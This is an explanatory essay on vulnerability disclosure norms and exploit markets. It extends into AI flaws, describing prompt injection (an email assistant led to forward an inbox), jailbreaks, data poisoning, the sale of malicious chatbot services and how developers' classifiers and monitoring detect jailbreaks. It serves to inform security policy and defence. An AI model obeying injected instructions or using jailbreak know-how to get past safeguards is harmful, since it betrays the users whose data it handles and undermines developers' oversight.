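# Reporting AI Vulnerabilities or Selling Them: Disclosure Norms, Exploit Markets and Incentives

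## What can someone who finds a flaw do with it?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a vendor, or the public, about a weakness in a computer system. Outsiders find many of these weaknesses, including academics, hobbyists, security firms and occasionally customers who come across them by accident. Over about thirty years, the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them have developed customs for dealing with each other, including deadlines, intermediaries and a public numbering system. AI developers have inherited these customs, but they also face kinds of flaws that nobody had in mind when the customs developed.

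A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes a narrower definition from the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the American non-profit MITRE manages. Under that definition, the weakness must be exploitable and must harm the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a component, meaning that an attacker can read what should be secret, change what should stay fixed, or take the component offline. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and many vulnerabilities never have one. A zero-day is a vulnerability its vendor does not yet know about, or an exploit for one, so called because the vendor has had zero days to fix it.

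### Four choices

Someone who finds a vulnerability can report it privately to the vendor, publish it, keep quiet about it, or sell it. The same person may choose differently from one case to the next. In the essay *Why I attack*, the security researcher Carlini (2024) describes doing the first three. In the early 2010s he found about a hundred flaws in web applications and told the developers, who fixed them and sometimes paid him. When he began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, he mostly published straight away, because hardly anyone was using such models and a delay would have protected nobody. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found that he could change any other student's enrolment if that student visited a web page he controlled. The enrolment system's developers had long since left, and students could not avoid using it. Publishing the flaw would have made an easy attack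 available without helping anyone, so he said nothing publicly for four years.

Selling covers three different trades. Many vendors run a bug bounty, a payment for a valid report of a flaw in their own products. Exploit brokers buy working exploits and resell them, mostly to governments that want to get into other people's devices. Criminal markets, often run through anonymous forums, supply buyers who want to steal, extort or spy. A bounty is a paid form of reporting, since the vendor learns of the flaw and can fix it. A broker's customer or a criminal needs the vendor not to know, because the exploit loses much of its value once a fix comes out. Rich (2014) observed in *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* that many bugs were never disclosed, and that whole companies lived on finding them and selling them to governments and other bidders.

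### How secrecy and full disclosure met in the middle

Private reporting is the oldest of these practices, and for a long time it worked badly. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) recalled that secrecy was the early norm, with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, serving as a clearing house for reports from 1988. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier (2007) wrote that vendors ignored these reports and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, vendors called it theoretical, and they fixed it only after the full details were published. Schneier's explanation is economic. A vulnerability mostly hurts users, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and acts in response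 to bad publicity.

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw at once, without waiting for a fix. Its main venue was Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993 for open discussion of vulnerabilities. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran the list, defended the practice in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. He argued that flaws do not stay secret, because the honest person who reports one may well not be the first to find it, and exploits often surfaced between the report and the patch. Rauch used the term more loosely than its critics did. He thought full disclosure was compatible with warning the vendor first, and Bugtraq encouraged posters to do so. He conceded that published exploits could cause major damage, but he thought the record was reassuring. He cited a recently published flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that left millions of machines vulnerable, of which attackers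 hit relatively few.

Two years later, the Code Red worm spread through another flaw in the same product. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed the people who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities. He pointed out that such instructions had been published for the vulnerabilities used by Code Red, Nimda and three other recent worms, and that some of the worms contained the published code down to the file names. He argued that administrators need the patch but have no use for instructions for exploiting the flaw.

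Culp's evidence that the worms' writers copied published work is strong, but it weakens Schneier's case less than it seems to. Schneier complained that vendors would not write patches unless somebody embarrassed them, while the worms spread because users had not installed patches that vendors had already released, in some cases a year earlier. Both can be true, in which case it makes sense to threaten the vendor with publication but give users some time before the details come out.

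Several people had already proposed roughly that. In 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy posted a policy to Bugtraq that gave vendors five working days to answer a report, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. That October CERT/CC announced that it would publish vulnerabilities within 45 days whether or not a patch was ready (Route Fifty, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, 2000). Christey and Wysopal's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002) set out duties for both sides, and the two submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The people in charge of its security work thought a code of conduct fell outside that job, eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* reported, and the two withdrew it. The practice spread anyway, and by 2007 Schneier called it normal procedure,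 adding that it stayed a good idea only as long as vendors still faced the threat of full disclosure.

The name "responsible disclosure" caused trouble for longer than the practice did. Most vendors used it to mean telling only the vendor until a patch was issued, however long that took. By that definition, a researcher who lost patience after a year and went public was irresponsible. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, in which the finder sets the timetable and the vendor adapts to it. Microsoft dropped the term in July 2010. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) proposed "coordinated" as a plainer description and made one substantive change, allowing finder and vendor to release details before a patch existed if attacks had begun. The researcher Dino Dai Zovi told Computerworld, in *Drop responsible from bug disclosures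 Microsoft urges*, that he was glad to see a "loaded term" go, though he thought the new policy "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

Coordinated disclosure now generally means telling the vendor privately, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo.

### An ordinary case, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed image crashes a photo program, and that an attacker can use the crash to run code on the victim's computer. She first checks that she can repeat the crash and that nobody has already reported it. Then she finds the vendor's security contact and sends everything the vendor needs to reproduce the problem, including any test program she has written. She notes the date she sent the report, because any disclosure deadline is counted from then.

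The vendor acknowledges the report. Christey and Wysopal's draft allowed seven days for this and said that acknowledging a report does not mean admitting the flaw is real. They wanted the acknowledgment because silence drives finders to give up on the process and go public.

The vendor's staff then triage the report: they try to reproduce the crash, decide whether it is a security problem, and rank it against everything else in the queue. Many disputes start at this stage, because the vendor may think the bug is harmless or fail to trigger it on its own machines. Christey and Wysopal advised vendors not to assume that the finder has shown the worst the bug can do, since a crash that looks minor can give an attacker control of the machine. They also advised looking for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product, because other people will look for them once the first one is public.

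The engineers then write a fix and test it, and the testing often takes longer than the writing. Microsoft explained in 2010 that even a 1% failure rate in an update could affect millions of its customers, and that checking an update against other products was the slow part. The vendor may send the patch to the researcher to see whether she can still exploit the flaw. The 2002 draft set a 30-day target for a fix, and finders were to grant more time to a vendor acting in good faith.

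Around this point the flaw gets a CVE number, such as CVE-2023-29374, made up of a year and a serial number. The number only identifies the flaw, but without it a scanner, a news story and a vendor's bulletin might describe the same flaw differently, and an administrator might look for three flaws instead of one. MITRE authorises other organisations, many of them vendors, to assign numbers for their own products. CERT/CC prefers that vendors do this, and assigns the number itself when no affected vendor can or will.

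Finally, the vendor releases the update and publishes an advisory, which normally credits the researcher, and she publishes her own account. Users are still exposed until they install the update. Attackers use this interval, called the patch gap, to compare the old and new versions of the program and find what the vendor repaired.

### What the deadline does

None of this obliges the vendor to finish a fix. The best-known answer comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, both Google's own and other companies'. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to a policy FAQ that the team has since updated (Project Zero, 2019). So the team set a publication date in advance and published on that date.

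Under the rule in force since 13 November 2026, Project Zero publishes the details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that this period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, because language models now help attackers find flaws and work backwards from patches. Project Zero previously waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing, so that users could update. If a vendor shipped a patch on day 83, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 113. When a vendor patches quickly, the current rule delays publication. The details of a flaw patched on day 47 would have come out on day 77, but now come out on day 90 unless the vendor asks for an earlier date.

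Project Zero no longer grants a two-week extension when a patch is nearly ready, and a flaw's severity doesn't affect the disclosure deadline. It still makes rare exceptions for hardware. Under its earlier policy, it allowed 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

A separate seven-day deadline applies to flaws that attackers are already using. Google explains in its general disclosure policy that more devices or accounts are compromised each day such a flaw stays secret and unpatched. A week may be too short to write a patch, but it should be enough for the vendor to advise users to switch off a feature or restrict access to it. If the week passes with neither a patch nor a warning, Google supports researchers who publish the details so that users can protect themselves.

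The deadline gives the vendor a date after which delay becomes embarrassing, and it limits how long users stay unaware of a danger that somebody else may also have found. Since July 2025, Project Zero has made the pressure on vendors public early by naming the vendor and product, without technical details, about a week after each report. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists, for instance, a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

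Project Zero argues that it seldom publishes an unfixed flaw and that doing so helps attackers less than one would think. By July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors fixed 95.5% in time. A modern attack also usually needs several flaws in a chain. Project Zero tends to publish only one of them, and it believes anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. The team adds that one vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

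These figures come from the people who enforce the deadline, and nobody ran a comparison without one. Google is also unusually hard for vendors to ignore. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying those other reports. Still, the contrast with the decade before is large, as Schneier's account of vendors' incentives would predict. The argument about chains looks weaker than it did in 2019, now that Project Zero itself expects attackers to turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately.

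### When several vendors share the flaw

The photo program in the example probably reads pictures with a free library that dozens of other products also use, so all of them have the same flaw. If one vendor releases a fix early, attackers can study it and attack the other vendors' customers. A single researcher would struggle to find all the vendors, let alone get them to agree on a release date.

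CERT/CC coordinates such cases. It checks the report and decides whether to accept it, and it turns down some valid ones because they are minor or its staff are busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendors, brings them together with the finder on a shared online platform, VINCE, and helps settle who assigns the CVE number. It then publishes a Vulnerability Note, generally aiming to do so 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor. It will negotiate over that date, and may publish sooner if it sees significant evidence of attacks. A researcher can also ask for this help when a single vendor never answers.

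Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen wide embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and disputes over whom to include. Telling more people in advance means more products are ready by the disclosure date, but it also makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC and Project Zero weigh that tradeoff differently, perhaps because CERT/CC's cases so often involve code that many vendors share.

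### Flaws in AI systems

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. Others lie in what a model has learned or in how it processes the text it receives. Six kinds of flaw come up most often.

- An ordinary software bug in an AI product is a mistake in the code around the model. The CVE catalogue has entries for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries on which developers build models, and a bad enough bug in such a library could let an intruder take over the server a model runs on.
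- In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf. An assistant sorting a user's email opens a message that tells it to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger, and it does.
- A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that a chatbot whose developer trained it to refuse help with building a weapon gives that help to the person typing.
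- Training-data extraction recovers text or images that a model learned from, which may include private information. Carlini and his colleagues did this to ChatGPT, told OpenAI, and waited the full 90 days before publishing.
- Data poisoning plants material in the data from which a model will later learn. Carlini's group showed that for under $100 an attacker could buy lapsed web addresses that public image collections still pointed to, and put any pictures there. They warned the collections' owners, who added integrity checks before the paper came out.
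- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misjudges it. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to make a malware detector from the company Cylance pass malicious programs as safe.

Some AI problems fit poorly into the older system for reporting software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC issued a Vulnerability Note for the Cylance case, for example, but it never received a CVE number. A bug in PyTorch clearly meets the CVE catalogue's definition of a vulnerability, but a jailbreak may reveal no secret, alter no file and interrupt no service, even when it is what the developer most wants to hear about. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed the wider word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope, including failures with no attacker, such as bias against a group that the developer's auditors never tested. In this wide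 sense, an AI flaw is any reportable weakness in an AI system, whether or not it is a security bug.

Unlike the photo program, a model is expected to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that a spam filter's maker learns almost nothing from a report that one bad message got through, while a report of an easy way to get any message through is useful. Fixing a flaw may require retraining the model rather than correcting a line of code. And when the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can change it without users seeing a new version number. The person who reported the flaw may be unable to reproduce it a month later and have no way to tell what was fixed.

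## Who buys exploits, and is there a market for AI flaws?

Governments and the companies that supply them buy the most expensive exploits, and criminals buy cheaper ones on closed forums. Both trades are secretive, but leaked emails, court cases and a few sellers' own accounts show roughly how they work and what buyers pay. There is hardly any record of a buyer paying for knowledge of a flaw in an AI model, though people do sell stolen accounts with AI companies, and chatbots that will help with crimes.

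### Brokers and their customers

Some exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them. Others find a buyer and take a commission, usually about 15 to 17%, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation of press reports, leaks and court records. The compilation covers three brokers that have published the prices they offer. Zerodium, an American company, started in 2015. Crowdfense, in Dubai, sells to police and intelligence agencies. Operation Zero, in St Petersburg, sells only to the Russian state and Russian companies, and is now under American sanctions.

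Some customers use the exploits themselves, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), which budgeted $25.1 million for covert purchases of vulnerabilities in 2013. Others are surveillance companies, which build exploits into spyware that a police force can operate without understanding the exploits. According to a leaked 2016 price list, the Israeli company NSO charged $500,000 to install its Pegasus spyware and $650,000 to use it on ten phones. A surveillance company can therefore earn money from many governments with one exploit until somebody fixes the flaw. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* (2026) reports that attackers are known to have used 90 zero-days in 2025. For the first time, surveillance companies accounted for more of the attributed cases than state espionage groups.

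The best evidence of such a company's purchases comes from emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker. Many exploit sellers dealt only with governments and turned the company away, so it bought from small, little-known suppliers (Tsyrklevich 2015, *Hacking Team*). It may therefore have paid less than an intelligence agency would have.

Buyers pay the most for exclusive exploits, which the seller promises not to sell to anyone else or report to the vendor. Each additional user makes it more likely that a victim will notice an attack and the vendor will find the cause. The compilation includes a forum seller who in 2024 asked half a bitcoin for a shared copy of an exploit for a corporate networking product and one bitcoin for the only copy.

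Buyers also protect themselves by paying in stages. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) described the usual terms as half up front, a quarter after 30 days if nobody has discovered the flaw, and the last quarter 30 days after that. Hacking Team bought its first Flash exploit from the Russian researcher Vitaliy Toropov on much the same schedule. Staged payment shifts some of the risk of an early patch to the seller and discourages them from offering the exploit to a second buyer in the meantime. A broker can hide the seller's identity from the customer, but the seller doesn't learn how the customer uses the exploit.

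### Advertised prices and documented sales

Most of the prices in news stories are offers. In 2026, ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, found Crowdfense still advertising up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and up to $5 million for an Android one. The compilation's highest Crowdfense figure is $9 million, for taking over a phone through a text message that the owner need not open. Copies of the published lists disagree. The compilation has Crowdfense offering $3–5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage exploits, while the security news site Red Hot Cyber reported up to $8 million in 2025. Red Hot Cyber also reported that a newer broker, Advanced Security Solutions, was offering up to $2 million for Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp exploits, and that Operation Zero was offering up to $20 million.

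These offers have risen steeply. Zerodium's list began at $500,000 for a complete iPhone attack in 2015 and reached $2 million in 2019. Phones have become harder to break into, and an attacker may now need one flaw to run code, another to get out of the app's restricted area, and a third to control the whole device. But published prices also serve as advertising and may not match what brokers pay. According to SecurityWeek, when Operation Zero announced its $20 million offer, its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that rival brokers were probably paying more than their listed prices. People in the trade also told Ablon and Bogart (2017), for the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that developers and brokers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them.

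Documented sales are fewer and much smaller. The compilation includes these:

| What changed hands | Buyer | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Flash exploits, non-exclusive, 2013–2015 | Hacking Team | $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000 | Leaked emails |
| Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive, 2014–2015 | Hacking Team | $80,500 (seller asked $100,000) | Leaked emails |
| Windows exploit, exclusive, 2014 | Hacking Team | $95,000 (seller asked $150,000) | Leaked emails |
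| iPhone exploit, 2012 | US government contractor | $250,000 | Press report |
| Method for unlocking an iPhone 5C, 2016 | FBI | $900,000 | Press report |
| Eight exploits stolen from an American contractor | Operation Zero | $1.3 million in all | Court case |

The last sale came to about $162,000 per exploit, and the compilation contrasts this with Operation Zero's offer of $20 million, more than a hundred times as much. The comparison is unfair to the broker, because the offer was for a complete takeover of a phone and the eight stolen exploits may have done far less. Still, it shows that the advertised maximum is a poor guide to what a typical exploit earns. The compilation should also be read with care, because it describes one of the best-known sales, discussed below, as a Linux kernel flaw sold in 2007, while the seller describes a different kind of Linux program and a payment in 2006.

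Ablon and Bogart's interviews suggest a similar range. Most sales to governments were between $50,000 and $100,000, and some reached $300,000. Complete iPhone attacks rarely reached $1 million. These figures are nearly ten years old, and the highest prices have probably risen since, but no comparable set of recent sales is public.

### Why exploits are hard to sell

Charlie Miller, a researcher who had spent five years at the NSA, tried to sell two exploits and wrote about both. To set a price, he first collected every figure he could find. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007), these figures suggested that an exploit for Internet Explorer might be worth anything from $5,000 to $250,000. Buyers cared about how many people used the program, whether it was on by default, whether the victim had to click on anything, and how reliably the exploit worked, but a seller could not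 work out a specific asking price from these factors or the figures Miller collected.

The seller also has to prove that the exploit works without giving it away. If she hands over the code, the buyer no longer needs to pay for it. If she attacks the buyer's computer, he can record the attack and copy it. If she attacks her own computer, he may suspect that she weakened its security in advance. Even describing the flaw can reveal too much. Miller gave the example of a flaw in a file-transfer program that an attacker can exploit before logging in. Very little of the program runs before login, so a competent buyer could read that part and find the flaw without paying.

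Miller proposed a meeting at which the buyer brings the software on disc and the seller brings a computer. The buyer installs the software while the seller watches, the seller attacks it over a direct cable, and the seller takes the computer home. This is slow and expensive, and a seller with doctored hardware could still cheat. He also suggested that the seller publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the exploit. The hash reveals nothing about the exploit but can later prove that the seller had it when the hash was published. This would establish who found the flaw first, but it would not get the seller paid. Her last resort is to threaten to publish the flaw, which would make it worthless both to a buyer who had stolen it and to her.

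The buyer also takes a risk, because the seller still knows how the exploit works after selling it. She could sell it again or report it to the vendor under another name, and the buyer would struggle to prove that she had.

Miller's own sales ran into most of these difficulties. He found a flaw in a common Linux network program in 2005 and spent more than eight months getting clearance from the NSA to release it. A friend with government contacts then offered it to agencies for a 10% commission. One agency offered $10,000. Another agreed to Miller's price of $80,000 so quickly that he suspected he should have asked for more. That agency would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do, so Miller handed over the code for the agency to adapt. After two weeks without an answer, he posted a hash of the exploit to a public mailing list in a disguised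 message. He then accepted $50,000 whether or not the agency got the exploit working, and received a cheque in September 2006.

The second sale failed because Microsoft patched the flaw before the deal was done. An acquaintance had found the flaw, which was in PowerPoint, on 20 January 2007, and Miller offered to help him sell it. They had a working exploit eight days later. Miller received offers as low as $5,000 before agreeing on $12,000 with a foreign security company, but the patch had already come out on 13 February. Miller had been ready to send the exploit before being paid, though he could not have recovered it if the company had refused to pay.

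Brokers have since solved some of these problems. They publish price lists, are easy to find, and risk their reputations if they cheat a seller. A seller still has to let the broker examine the exploit before it commits to a price, and a patch can still suddenly destroy the exploit's value.

### How long an exploit keeps its value

Miller lost the PowerPoint exploit after 24 days, but Ablon and Bogart found that the exploits they studied usually lasted much longer. They examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that one group of exploit developers had accumulated between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities other people had since found and made public. Using 127 of them, they estimated that a vulnerability stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average after the group found it. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted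 more than nine and a half years.

The study's most quoted result is that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. That figure describes a stockpile of old exploits, so someone selling a new one needs the first-year rate instead. In the study's survival table, 26 of the 127 vulnerabilities, about one in five, became public within a year of their discovery. If those cases were spread evenly over the year, an exploit would have roughly a 3% chance of being exposed during the 60 days of a staged payment. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, less than its own.

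The data came from a single group, which removed some of the most sensitive cases. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the study measured how often someone else makes a flaw public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Public discovery is the right measure for a seller, because a flaw loses its commercial value once it is public. The data also stop in March 2016, long before language models began finding software flaws in large numbers, so a similar collection would probably lose its value faster today.

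Ablon and Bogart also estimated the labour cost of producing an exploit at about $30,000. They based this on about a month to find a vulnerability, a median of 22 days to write the exploit, and a developer earning $150,000 a year plus overheads. The estimate excludes equipment and weeks spent finding nothing, but it suggests that sales at $50,000 or more can pay for skilled work.

### What criminals pay

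Much of the criminal trade is in exploits for flaws that vendors have already patched. This trade survives because many victims take months to install updates.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) is the most careful study of such a market. Allodi spent about six months building a reputation under a false identity on Russian hacking forums before the administrators of one closed market let him in. He then read its records from July 2010 to April 2017. To limit the number of fake products, he counted only exploits that sellers identified by CVE number, and he excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or reported for fraud. That left 89 exploits, sold in 38 packages, for 57 vulnerabilities in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle products.

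The packages cost between $100 and $8,000. A package sold on its own, usually containing one exploit, cost about $3,000 on average. Renting an exploit kit, a web server that attacks the visitors a customer sends to it, cost roughly $150 to $2,000 for two or three weeks. These prices were similar to or higher than what legitimate bug-hunting programmes paid at the time. Forum members mostly ignored zero-days. In a random sample of 50 posts mentioning exploits, only one advertised a zero-day, and nothing suggested that anyone had bought it.

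The forum handled trust better than Miller's market did. Most sellers used its escrow service, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has the goods. Administrators punished sellers who cheated and stopped people from selling what was already free. One member wanted $3,000 for a Windows exploit, but an administrator blocked the sale because code for crashing the same program was already public and a full exploit would soon follow.

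Adverts for zero-days do appear elsewhere, at much higher prices. For *Dark Deals*, Pavlovskaia and Belousov (2024) of the security company Kaspersky collected 414 adverts from dark-web markets and criminal Telegram channels between January 2023 and May 2024. About half were for zero-days or very recent flaws. Sellers typically asked $60,000 to $250,000 for a zero-day that gives an attacker full control of a Windows computer they have already accessed, and $500 to $10,000 for a similar exploit for a known flaw. One seller asked $1.8 million for an Outlook exploit, but other forum members doubted that anyone would pay that much.

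These are asking prices, and the 414 adverts include repeats and probably some frauds. Pavlovskaia and Belousov say that sellers often show incomplete or faked demonstrations, so nobody can tell how many of the exploits worked. Allodi's figures are also asking prices, but he had seven years of discussion in which buyers complained or returned to buy more, so his figures are better evidence of actual trade, though in cheaper products.

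Some of the trade has also moved away from exploits. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* described fewer adverts for exploits and more sellers offering access to networks that had already been broken into. A customer who wants to steal a company's files may not care which flaw let the intruder in. The same has happened with AI, where buyers usually want a model's answers and have little interest in how the seller gets them.

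### What people sell from AI systems

Reports about criminal use of AI describe people selling jailbreak prompts, subscriptions to chatbots that don't refuse, and other people's accounts or API keys. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a hosted model and identifies the customer the developer should bill.

*Malla*, a 2024 study by Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University, is the fullest count of malicious chatbot services and describes the market in its first year. Between April and October 2023, the researchers searched underground marketplaces and public chatbot-hosting sites, and examined 212 malicious services and projects built on language models. Sellers advertised 14 of them underground, and the rest were chatbots on the public sites. The researchers identified eight underlying models and collected 182 prompts for getting past the safeguards of commercial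 ones. Subscriptions cost from a few dollars to about $200 a month, and one service, WormGPT, took in about $28,000 in two months.

That is a real income, but it is less than Hacking Team paid for any one of its Flash exploits. Customers paid to avoid setting up the service themselves, not to buy flaws. Some of the services ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with their safeguards removed. Others passed the customer's question to a commercial model with a jailbreak attached. The models of 2023 are long out of date, so the study is better evidence of how this business works than of its present size.

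More recent reports describe the same sort of business. In early 2025 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to the company, they collected customers' login details that had been left exposed online, used them to get into paid AI accounts, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. This is a documented trade in AI access, and it depended as much on stolen accounts as on methods for getting round the safeguards. In November 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that underground sellers were advertising a growing range of AI tools for phishing, writing malware and looking for vulnerabilities. In February 2026 it described one called Xanthorox, which its seller presented as a specially built private model but which ran on existing commercial and open-source products, including Google's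 own Gemini. Google's reports don't show how many customers paid for these tools.

The evidence on a market for jailbreaks mostly shows concern about one rather than actual sales. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks of its models and leaked API keys, but the report gives no count of what they found. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) repeat the worry that a researcher with no good way to report a jailbreak might sell it, but they give no example of anyone doing so. They cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to write them. Those reports show that dangerous people want jailbreaks, though a group that trains its members to write them has less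 reason to buy them.

None of these sources documents the sale of a private, universal jailbreak for a leading model. Such a sale may still have happened, since secret sales leave few traces, as in the software trade. But sales of software exploits have left some evidence at every level, from forum posts to court judgments, while for jailbreaks even reliable asking prices are missing. The broker lists in the compilation offer money for exploits for phones, browsers, messaging apps and web servers, but none has an entry for an AI model.

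### Why a jailbreak is hard to sell

Anyone selling a jailbreak usually has to compete with free ones. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that many effective universal jailbreaks were public and worked on most models then available, except those protected by additional filters. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on social media for the attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models just by combining simple techniques that were already public, which a patient buyer could also do.

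A jailbreak also loses its value differently from a software exploit. Criminals keep paying for a Windows exploit after the patch comes out because some computers remain unpatched. When a developer changes a model on its own servers, every user gets the change at once, though the old jailbreak may still work on other companies' models. Hosted models therefore have no close equivalent to the large criminal trade in known software flaws.

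Anthropic says it can often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days of learning about it by adjusting its classifiers, the separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. In one test, the company used a language model to generate variations on known attacks and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to about 0.5%. Training took less than an hour and evaluation another hour or two, though putting a new classifier into service can take days. Exploit buyers pay in stages, so a seller whose jailbreak stopped working after ten days would receive only the first half of the price.

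The developer also has a chance to see a jailbreak each time someone uses it, because every question passes through the developer's servers. A software exploit runs on the victim's device, so the software's vendor may never see a copy. Anthropic also runs slower, more thorough checks on its traffic afterwards to look for attacks that the first filter missed. A buyer who uses a jailbreak heavily therefore makes it more likely that the developer will find it.

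Open-weight models also limit the price of a jailbreak. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't patch that copy or monitor its use. That person needs a jailbreak only for tasks that a hosted model can do and the downloaded one can't. For writing a phishing email, a hosted model's extra capability is worth very little.

In one respect, jailbreaks are easier to sell than Miller's exploits. The buyer can choose a question, and the seller can put it to the model and send back the answer, which proves that the jailbreak works but doesn't reveal it. The seller can also keep answering questions and charge for each answer instead of selling the jailbreak, which may be why the AI trade consists largely of chatbot subscriptions. A subscription lets the seller keep the prompt secret and replace it when it stops working.

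### When a jailbreak could be worth buying

The economics change for a jailbreak that is universal, secret and effective against a leading model's strongest safeguards. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifiers in a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. They needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. At the pay that Ablon and Bogart assumed for exploit developers, 50 hours of work would cost about $5,000, against $30,000 for a typical software exploit. That estimate counts only the people who succeeded. The rarity of success would raise the price, though many of the answers were less detailed than an unprotected model's, which would lower it.

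Anthropic thinks someone trying to build a weapon is unlikely to be able to buy such a jailbreak. It reasons that the seller would have to find it well before the many people who look for jailbreaks to claim a bounty or to post online, and then sell it only to people who would not reveal it. The weapon builder would have to be one of those few buyers, and would risk being caught making the purchase.

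The market for jailbreaks depends heavily on how often two people find the same one, and nobody has published a figure comparable to Ablon and Bogart's. In their data, most software flaws stayed secret for years even though many other people were looking. If leading models contain hundreds of different jailbreaks, one person's discovery might also go unnoticed for a long time, provided the developer doesn't block it while fixing a similar one. But then a buyer could probably find one himself and would have little reason to pay much. A high price requires a jailbreak that is hard to find and a developer that is slow to fix it, as some may be. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

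Other AI flaws may suit the existing exploit trade better. A spy agency could use a prompt injection that makes a target's email assistant forward his messages, because that does the same job as a phone exploit. It has little use for a chatbot's forbidden answers if its own experts already know them. The prompt injection would still pass through the developer's servers, though, and could stop working without warning. These sources document no sale of such an attack either, so we can only guess whether this market exists.

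A stolen API key may be more valuable than a jailbreak. Anthropic lets some vetted organisations use its models without the classifiers that block dangerous answers, and it asks its monitoring firms to look especially for those organisations' keys. Someone with such a key would not need to defeat the classifiers, and would get answers without the loss of detail that jailbreaks often cause. They could use it until the organisation or Anthropic noticed the theft and cancelled the key.

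## What legal risks do selling and reporting carry?

No American law forbids selling an exploit as such. Miller's sale to a US agency was legal, and contractors regularly sell exploits to governments. Whether a particular sale is a crime depends mostly on who owns the exploit, who is buying it, and what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. Reporting a flaw is also legal, but the testing that preceded the report may have been illegal, and a researcher who reports under her own name tells the company who did the testing.

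### When a sale becomes a crime

American courts can punish someone who deliberately helps with a crime as if they had committed it. A seller who knows that a buyer means to break into a company's network therefore risks being charged with conspiracy or with aiding the break-in. A seller who only suspects it is harder to convict. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is stricter, because it makes supplying a hacking tool an offence if the supplier believes somebody will probably use it to break the Act. Someone advertising on a dark-web forum would struggle to plead ignorance under either law. Sales to governments are different, because police and intelligence agencies often have legal authority to break into devices, at least in their own country.

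Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret, and a zero-day exploit fits that description well. Employees break this law if they sell their employer's exploits. A researcher who finds a flaw on her own usually owns what she sells, though her employment contract may give it to her employer.

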